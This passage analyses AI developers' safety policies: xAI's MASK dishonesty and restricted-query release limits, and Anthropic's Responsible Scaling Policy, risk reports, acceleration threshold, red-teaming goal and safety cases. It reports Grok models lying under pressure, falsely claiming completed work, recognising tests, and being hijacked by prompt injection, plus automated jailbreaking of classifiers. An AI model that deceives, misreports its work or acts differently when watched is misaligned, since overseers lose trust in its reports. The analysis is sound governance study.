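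It is harder to decide how strict the limit should be. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can identify in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit based on principle. Khalaf and colleagues partly answer this with an algorithm that finds the best number of candidates for best-of-n, but it needs a sample of answers with true scores as well as proxy scores. Developers can get true scores for the correctness of a sum or, at some cost, for people's preferences. No such sample exists for an objective such as "no significant additional risk to the public", so any limit on optimisation has to rest partly on judgement.

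## xAI's benchmark thresholds for releasing models

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, made two test scores a condition for releasing a model. The model had to lie on fewer than half the questions in a public honesty test called MASK, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted knowledge about biology and chemistry. Within a month xAI released one model that lied on MASK far more often than the limit allowed and another that exceeded the limit in one of its two modes. In June 2026 xAI dropped both numbers from its policy.

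### The two limits and the objectives behind them

xAI (2025) published a draft policy in February and promised an update within three months. The update took six, and in July the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished *Risk Management Framework* from xAI (2025) carries the date 20 August, as do Grok 4's safety results. It contains these limits, which xAI calls "risk acceptance criteria":

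| Safety objective | Indicator | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk that a model helps someone cause serious harm | share of restricted biology and chemistry queries that it answers | less than 1 in 20 |
| Reduce tendencies, such as deception, that could make people lose control of a model | dishonesty rate on MASK | less than 1 in 2 |

xAI gives no reason for either level, and does not set out what happens to a model that misses one. It also leaves itself an exception, because the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. The limits were therefore less strict than they looked, and in practice closer to the NRC's safety goals than to a legal limit.

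An answer rate of 1 in 20 also gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asked 14 differently worded questions would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones, but a determined person can keep looking for a wording that works.

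### How MASK separates a lie from a mistake

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK ("Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge") as 1,000 questions that test whether a model reports its beliefs faithfully under pressure to lie. The tester records the model's answer in a situation where lying is advantageous, then uses a separate, neutral situation to find out what the model believes, and compares the two.

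Suppose a travel company instructs a model to promote its tours of China, and tells it to present the Great Wall as visible from the Moon. A customer asks whether that is true. In separate conversations, with no tours to sell, the tester asks the model the same thing several times. These are some of the possible results for this invented item:

| Neutral answers | Answer to the customer | Result |
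|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | "Yes, you can see it from the Moon" | lie |
| no, no, no | "It is one of the world's great sights" | evasion, not a lie |
| yes, yes, yes | "Yes, you can see it from the Moon" | mistake, not a lie |
| yes, no, yes | "Yes, you can see it from the Moon" | no consistent belief, not a lie |

The customer hears the same false statement in three of the four cases, but only one counts as a lie. xAI calculates

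dishonesty rate = questions where the model contradicts a consistent belief ÷ all questions.

The dishonesty rate depends on whether the denominator includes questions on which the model has no consistent belief. Suppose a model has no consistent belief on 200 of the 1,000 questions and lies on 430 of the rest. Its dishonesty rate is 43%, which is within xAI's limit, but it lied on 54% of the questions on which it had a consistent belief. A model can also improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent in its beliefs.

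### The scores, release by release

xAI publishes its results in model cards, the reports that accompany its releases. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

| Model and date of card | Dishonesty rate | Compared with the 50% limit | Honesty measures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | 7 points under | instruction in the system prompt |
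| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | 21.9 points over | none |
| Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, September 2025 | 47% | 3 points under | conflicting statements |
| Grok 4 Fast without reasoning | 63% | 13 points over | conflicting statements |
| Grok 4.1 with reasoning, November 2025 | 49% | 1 point under | honesty training |
| Grok 4.1 without reasoning | 46% | 4 points under | honesty training |
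| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% (modified MASK) | 23 points under | training penalties for deception |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% (MASK-Rectified) | no limit in force | system prompts that encourage honesty |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.90% (MASK-Rectified) | no limit in force | system prompts that encourage honesty |

Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, exceeded the limit six days after the date on the framework. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) doesn't mention the limit. It says the score raises no serious concerns because xAI doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, though it acknowledges that they could. It also suggests that xAI's safety training may have contributed to the score by teaching the model to answer every query that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

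Some of the passing scores were too close to the limit to be convincing. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations that matter, a model that lies half the time would score 49% or less about 27% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 50%, xAI would need a score of about 47.4% or less. Grok 4.1 with reasoning scored higher than that, and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning scored barely low enough.

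### How easily the score moves

A short instruction is enough to change the result. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives scores with and without three extra sentences in the system prompt, which tell the model who it is, ask it to be truthful, and ask it to remind users of the truth if they want false information:

| Grok 4 Fast | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
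| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

The same model can therefore lie on 21% to 63% of the questions. xAI's limit specifies the benchmark but not the mode or the system prompt, so a developer could choose the conditions after seeing the results. Ulurmak and Kurban's advice to state the conditions of a test also applies here.

Using an honesty instruction in a test is legitimate if users get the same instruction. Grok 4 had one by the time xAI published its 43% score in August 2025, so that figure describes the product at that time, at least where nobody changed the prompt. It is unclear whether Grok 4 Fast had one. xAI says in one part of the card that it had implemented this measure, but in another that the deployed system prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. It recommends that developers who need a truthful model add one.

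Training can also lower the score. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that honesty training made the model lie less, but gives no score from before the training. Both versions scored worse than Grok 4. For Grok 4.20, xAI had another language model judge the severity of any undesirable behaviour, and reduced the reward accordingly. Some of these penalties came from training environments designed to provoke the behaviour, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI does not disclose how closely those environments resemble MASK. If they resemble it closely, the 27% may partly reflect practice on similar questions, a risk with any measure that developers optimise.

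The scoring rules have changed as well. xAI used a modified version of MASK for Grok 4.20 without describing the modification. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI, July 2026), published under xAI's new trading name, introduced "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The change is well justified, since a model that voices a villain in a story isn't deceiving anyone. But the pressure in a MASK question can itself come from a role, like that of the travel company's assistant, so the score depends heavily on what the grader considers obvious.

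Suppose a model lies on 270 of 1,000 questions under the old rules, and the new grader classifies 260 of those answers as role-play. The dishonesty rate falls from 27% to 1% without any change in the model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the actual fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the change in grading, because the model cards don't report either model's score under the other's rules. European air traffic regulators had a similar problem when they revised their questionnaire, but they at least traced individual questions from one version to the next.

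### Whether a good score means a safer model

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which an AI system pursues its own aims with disastrous results. xAI reasons that a tendency to deceive may make a loss of control more likely. That is plausible, because people who supervise an AI system often rely on what it tells them. But a model could say something false when an employer asks it to without hiding anything from the people in charge, and vice versa.

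SpaceXAI also tests whether Grok 4.5 claims to have done work that it never did, such as editing a file or running a command. Its reports were fully true 84% of the time, a better result than either of the two competing models in the comparison. The remaining 16% is about 24 times its dishonesty rate on MASK-Rectified. Some of those false reports may be honest mistakes, which MASK deliberately leaves out, but they can still mislead a supervisor into believing that a program passed tests that nobody ran.

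Scores on tests without a limit also got worse while the MASK score improved:

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 with reasoning | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | 43% | 49% | 27% |
| Harmful tasks performed as an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Successful attempts to hijack the model (AgentDojo) | 2% | 5% | 33% |

Differences in how xAI ran the tests may explain part of this, but a rise from 2% to 33% is large. xAI says that better instruction-following may have improved Grok 4.20's honesty, and that it also made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. In a separate audit, such prompts led to violations in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. A release rule based only on MASK would have counted the change as progress. xAI concluded that, with its safeguards, Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models.

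Test recognition adds further doubt because, as xAI warned in its 2025 framework, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 9% of cases during the audit, Grok 4.20 wrote that it suspected a test, and xAI acknowledges that the model may have noticed others without mentioning it. The audit doesn't show whether this affected the MASK score, which came from a different set of questions.

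### What the limits did achieve

MASK is a public benchmark, so an outsider with access to a model can run the test and compare the result with the limit. After the first release, the developer also can't quietly change the limit to suit a model's score. Even a weak limit can exclude a very bad model with little downside, if the developer enforces it.

The limit made it easy to notice that xAI had not enforced it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, as first posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule made no exception for programming models. If xAI had promised only "acceptable honesty", its explanation for releasing Grok Code Fast 1 would have been much harder to dispute. The post still calls the thresholds "near-meaningless", because meeting them is little evidence of safety. When AI Lab Watch republished the post a week later, xAI had not replied, and the author reported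 that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the criticism.

This criticism of the level is persuasive. In the earlier robotaxi example, the camera's limit followed from how many pedestrians the whole car was allowed to miss. xAI has no comparable calculation linking a 50% dishonesty rate to the chance of losing control of a model. xAI also did not set the limit in advance for Grok 4, which was already on sale and scored 43% in a model card dated the same day as the framework.

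The limit on restricted queries was harder for outsiders to check, because xAI built that test privately with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In November 2025, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries and no restricted chemistry queries. When the queries included a prompt injection, an attempt to override the system's instructions, the filter missed 20% of the biology queries and 12% of the chemistry queries. The model might still refuse some of the queries that the filter missed. If it answered a quarter of the biology queries missed under attack, its overall answer rate for biology queries with prompt injections would be exactly 5%. xAI did not publish that overall rate or say whether the limit applied to attacks. In its April 2026 card, xAI says only that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests.

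xAI's other refusal results show why independent checks matter. In November the company disclosed that earlier cards had reported results for English prompts only, although it had described the test as covering six languages. It corrected the error itself, but readers of the earlier cards had no means of finding it.

### From fixed scores to overall judgement

In December 2025, xAI renamed its policy the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and adapted it to a new California law (xAI, 2025). The renamed policy kept both limits and the plan to add thresholds for other benchmarks. The version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) contains neither limit and does not mention MASK. Much of its terminology comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but xAI does not explain why it removed the limits.

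The new policy still requires xAI to find the risks acceptable before it releases a model. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them. The decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. This could lead to better decisions, since a reviewer can now discount a good MASK score if other results are alarming. The policy also drops the earlier statement that a release's benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. But an outsider can no longer compare a published score with a published limit, and has to trust the judgment of a company that wants to release its product.

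SpaceXAI now calls its MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 the dishonesty rate nearly tripled, from 0.67% to 1.90%, and the policy does not specify how large an increase would require a response. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* places the model below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. The model scored 67.4% on one of the tests used for this, on troubleshooting in virology laboratories, whereas xAI had earlier put human experts at 22.1%. The June framework gives no value for the threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell how close 67.4% is to it.

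## Anthropic's safety policy: public goals, self-grading and regular review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved from fixed requirements towards judgement four months before xAI did, and explained its reasons at length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. For more than two years it committed the company to hold back any model that lacked adequate safeguards against its dangers. Since February 2026 Anthropic has relied mainly on regular risk reports and on public goals, grading its own progress towards them. The policy still has a numerical test for whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold.

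### From required safeguards to strong arguments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says the company originally promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". To make this checkable, Anthropic defined dangerous abilities as capability thresholds and tied them to required safeguards. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers.

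The first version also required Anthropic to test its models every three months, and the tests had to leave a margin equivalent to a sixfold scale-up between a model that passed and the threshold. After a year Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

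In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the three-month deadline had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, in which staff worked to the deadline because it is much easier to check whether a test was on time than whether it was any good. The longer interval left more time for a dangerous ability to appear between tests, although the new rule also required tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.

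Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin at the same time because nobody could confidently predict how much more capable a larger model would be. There was no reliable way to measure the margin, although the number had looked precise.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users finding a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). Eight days after the change, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The argument is plausible, but a requirement does not bind Anthropic tightly if the company can loosen it the week before it takes effect.

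By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. One threshold, for AI research, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

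Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. They say the old policy set out which safeguards each level of capability required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it did not have them. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

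Anthropic mostly recommends that developers present arguments instead of lists of safeguards. At the threshold for novel biological weapons, for instance, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely. This is similar to requiring a safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument and would like third parties to decide.

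### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. For each threat, the report must estimate the risk left after safeguards, state whether Anthropic has crossed the relevant threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also revisit the previous report and list any changes to safeguards and any missed goals.

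That last duty can expose embarrassing facts. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in the use of its biological weapons classifiers in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded its own verdict from February. The disclosure suggests that the reviews are more than a formality, although the gap lasted longer than the interval between reports.

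Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. The company must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also ask for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report and thinks it should next time. He also complains that Anthropic's report concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions.

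METR, which had struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed parts of both reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A requirement for strong arguments has some force if a reviewer can publish a finding like this, but Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead.

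### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic has revised the AI research threshold several times since adding it in 2024. Under the July 2026 version there are two ways to meet it. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires

- a rate of progress that is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help,
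- a plausible case that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and
- a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy's example is a baseline year in which computing power grows threefold and the efficiency of algorithms improves threefold, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is 81× a year. A scale-up of 18× is not enough, because progress of this kind multiplies from year to year. The rate relative to the baseline is

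ln(scale-up) ÷ ln 9.

These are some possible years, of which the second and the last two are invented for comparison:

| | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective scale-up | Rate relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Algorithms improve somewhat faster | 3× | 6× | 18× | 1.3 |
| AI greatly speeds up research | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| The company buys far more chips | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |

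Progress is the same in the last two years, but the final year would not meet the threshold if automation did not contribute to it. To apply the test, Anthropic therefore has to estimate both how fast progress is and how much automation contributes to it, and no benchmark measures that contribution directly.

Under the July revision, the threshold is also not met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3× a year without the tools but stays at 9× with them. AI has doubled the rate, since one year at 9× equals two years at 3× (3 × 3 = 9), but 9× is no faster than the best earlier years. Anthropic reasons that progress in this case might continue at a steady pace, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement.

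Doubling researchers' productivity is also different from doubling the pace of progress. METR polled and interviewed Anthropic staff during an 11-week investigation in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet benchmark scores had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. People may overrate their own productivity, and research also depends on steps that AI assistance does not speed up, such as training a model.

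### How Anthropic came to meet the threshold

In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

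Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

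As Zinner explains, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, which is sensible here because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

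Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, and promises a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy. His argument is reasonable, but it means Anthropic has the most reason to keep secret the evidence for the policy's most important threshold.

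It is also unclear what the declaration requires. The duty to get an outside review, and some of the commitments to delay, apply to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic based its decision on expectations about future models, so it could argue that no existing model is covered. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

### A red-teaming goal, completed early

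The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress against these goals, but calls them "not hard commitments". It hopes that publishing them will push departments to work together, and promises to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't achieve it. Several of the goals also appear in the policy as Anthropic's plans for dealing with automated AI research, so completing them matters more now that the company has declared the threshold for such research met.

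One of Anthropic's public goals concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the February 2026 wording. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks for the chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. This was meant to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than bounty hunters, eventually including large teams working for a state. Anthropic would write a report judging whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

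On 19 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the goal. It had built an automated system and tried it on eight questions from its bounties, against three generations of classifiers, which gives

8 × 3 = 24 question-classifier pairs.

The system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. The result is impressive, and comparing the system with the best entry on each pair is a stricter test than comparing it with a typical participant.

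However, the 24 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. If they were independent trials, the absence of any losses would show with 95% confidence that people would beat the system on fewer than 12% of such pairs. But a system that handles a question well against one classifier will probably handle it well against the next generation too. If only the eight questions count as independent, the upper bound is 31%. Comparing the best entries also doesn't show which side found a greater variety of jailbreaks, and variety matters to a defender who has to block all of them.

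The comparison was also narrower than the goal, since it covered only biological weapons classifiers and the goal had also mentioned chemical ones. Neither the goal nor the result measures how Anthropic would fare against a state. The system may find more jailbreaks than hundreds of bounty hunters and still miss one that a well-funded team would find. Anthropic had said only that success "could" put it in a position to stay ahead of such a team, so the test was a first step towards that purpose.

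Anthropic set the test, ran it, judged the result and removed the goal from the Roadmap. It plans to publish a fuller account. It could also keep the bounties running as a separate check. If its engineers now tune the classifiers against the automated system, that system's failure to break a classifier will become a less reliable sign that the classifier is secure.

### The goal on Claude's Constitution, retired

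Claude's Constitution is a document in which Anthropic sets out the character and principles it wants Claude to have. The Roadmap goal was to make the measures that keep training in line with it more complete and systematic, by 1 October 2026. In the long run, Anthropic wanted Claude's egregious violations of the Constitution in real use to be rare, at least those that Claude itself could detect. It left that outside the test for this goal, which had several parts:

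| What Anthropic planned | What it reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the published Constitution up to date | done |
| Check a representative sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution | done at first, then stopped as a routine |
| Assess Claude's behaviour, partly by examining the model's internal workings | done |
| Thoroughly test the arguments for Claude's good behaviour, for example with deliberately misaligned models | done, but less extensively than intended |

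Anthropic retired this goal "in its current form" 18 days after the target date, without marking it as completed, to spend more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment. It retained only the commitment to update the published Constitution and set no new date for the rest.

Almost every part of the test concerned a procedure. Anthropic could have completed all of these procedures while Claude's behaviour in real use got worse. Europe's targets for air traffic safety management had the same weakness. The long-term aim came closer to an outcome, but it did not define "rare" with a number.

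Anthropic stopped the routine check of training data because it had found nothing that existing reviews were missing, and a later repeat again flagged nothing. That could mean the data are clean or that the check misses violations, particularly since it relied on inconsistencies Claude can detect. Planting known violations in the sample, much as the imaginary pool uses manikins in its drills, would help tell these apart. If the check found all of 30 planted examples, the rule of three would put its miss rate for similar ones at no more than about 10%, and a clean result would then be evidence that such violations are rare.

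Anthropic had already changed the wording once. It first promised to update the published Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July it changed this to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text. Suppose the company rewrites the Constitution on 1 January and deploys the resulting model on 1 May. The old deadline would have been 1 April, and the new one is 30 July. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and there is little reason to publish a draft that has not yet shaped a model. But the 90 days now start later, so the deadline will be easier to meet in 2027 than under the original wording.

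Outsiders can make such comparisons because Anthropic keeps an archive of the old goals and a dated log of changes, which makes its self-grading more credible. According to the log, Anthropic moved a security project's deadline from May to September because it had assigned staff to other security work. Anthropic later reported that it had "broadly achieved" the project's substance, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description.

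### The dispute over binding thresholds

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee, gives a personal defence of the new policy. He argues that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The three-month testing interval, which made tests more frequent but not better, is a documented example. He expects some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

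A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post remembers it differently. He says that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the policy, they told him it was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments to him had been consistent. Both accounts can be accurate, since a policy can be a commitment until the company revises it. But people outside the company may have relied on that commitment more than the written policy justified.

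Mowshowitz objects that little in the policy now binds Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* he discusses criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3 gave up the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. The remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay to match their protections. Neither condition holds in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a commitment would matter most.

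Anthropic's procedural commitments are firmer. They include a schedule for Risk Reports, a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures, and protection for employees who report violations. The company also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has announced a six-week delay, planned to last until January, and that the company will extend it if not satisfied with its progress. This shows that a developer may slow down without a binding rule, though the company still decides what counts as satisfactory.

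Supporters of quantitative limits want companies to have less discretion. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has called for quantitative thresholds tied to risk. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative limit on acceptable risk. They also estimated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks. The scoring predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so it covers the older, more binding version.

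A threshold tied to risk, unlike xAI's limit on lying, starts from an amount of harm. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model helps cause a biological attack. Analysts estimate that 50 groups a year would try to use it for this, and that each would have a 1% chance of success if nothing stopped them. Without safeguards, the expected number of attacks is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year. The safeguards can therefore fail against no more than

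0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 1 group in 5,000.

This calculation makes its assumptions explicit, so a critic can argue that there are 5 such groups rather than 50, which would change the limit to 1 in 500. But the regulator would need about 15,000 independent attacks without a success to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, and Anthropic's red-teaming comparison used eight questions. For now, such a threshold would have to rest partly on argument.

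The AI research threshold would also be hard to enforce as a law that halts development once AI progress has doubled in speed. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is too imprecise to show whether that has happened. The outcome would therefore depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on the exact threshold. Development would continue if the regulator had to prove that the rate had doubled, because the true figure could be 1.5, but it would stop if the developer had to prove that it had not, because the figure could be 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the same evidence and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line already.

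The evidence so far partly supports both Karnofsky and his critics. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval and the sixfold margin supports Karnofsky, because both numbers were fixed before anyone knew how to use them well. The history of the AI research threshold favors his critics. Without the factor of 2, METR would have had nothing definite to compare with its own figures, and Anthropic might never have had to tell investors that it had crossed a threshold. A number can be useful in this way even if crossing it does not automatically halt anything, as with the NRC's safety goals.

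### Reviews required by law

Several jurisdictions now require developers to review their frameworks on a schedule. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's law is SB 53, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Review of the safety framework | Other intervals |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate | updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions |
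| California, SB 53 | at least once a year | changes published with reasons within 30 days; summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | once a year | |

A yearly review is frequent compared with the EU's five-year cycle for air traffic, but slow for AI. Anthropic declared its threshold met about three months after reporting an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. The reports on models and internal use, which come more often, are therefore more likely to catch such a change, as is the early review the Code requires when a company has reason to doubt its framework.

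The rules mostly leave the choice of levels to the developer. The EU Code requires a company to define its own measurable tiers of risk. SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, without prescribing their values. Regulators can check that a company has carried out its review and explained its changes, but the rules set no common number that every model must meet.

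Companies have responded with separate documents for this purpose. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has a compliance framework for legal requirements, separate from its RSP. Calvin criticises Anthropic's framework as weaker than the RSP and says it has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Such models matter a great deal for automated research, since the fastest ones METR examined had not been released.

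The separation matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A company that writes a strict numerical limit into that document turns a voluntary promise into a legal risk, whereas a promise to use good judgement is much harder to break. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their legal frameworks vague, unless regulators set minimum standards for their contents.

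## Safety cases for frontier AI: using indicators as evidence

Anthropic now asks AI developers for strong arguments that their models are safe enough, and the laws in Europe, California and New York mostly let companies choose their own thresholds. A safety case sets out such an argument in full so that others can look for weak points. For a general-purpose model, a safety case uses indicators both before and after release. Test results before release serve as evidence for particular claims. The developer has to keep measuring after release because many users will find abilities and weaknesses that a small team of testers missed.

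### What the case has to argue

The safety case for the imaginary swimming pool had a claim, an argument and evidence. Buhl and colleagues add a fourth part, the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch of a case for a chatbot, the scope covers who can use the model, which safeguards run alongside it, and how much more capable it may become before the case expires. The sketch leaves a margin for some further training and for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and tools people use with the model. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case. Such a margin is sensible but hard to set, as Anthropic found before it dropped its own.

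*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to help someone do serious harm, based on low scores on tests of dangerous skills. In a control case, the model has those skills, but the developer argues that safeguards keep people from using them, based on how rarely attackers get past the safeguards. Inability cases are simpler, but fewer models qualify for them as capabilities improve.

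Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must show that a model stays below the thresholds in the developer's own safety framework and explain why a model below those thresholds is safe. xAI never gave that explanation for its 50% limit on lying.

A case about the model alone also leaves out how people will use it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a case for the whole system, which they want to be balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four connected arguments:

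- an ethical argument about trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy and fairness
- an argument about the system around the model, including the people who supervise it
- an argument about any models trained for one specific purpose
- an argument about general-purpose models, their dangerous abilities and their guardrails

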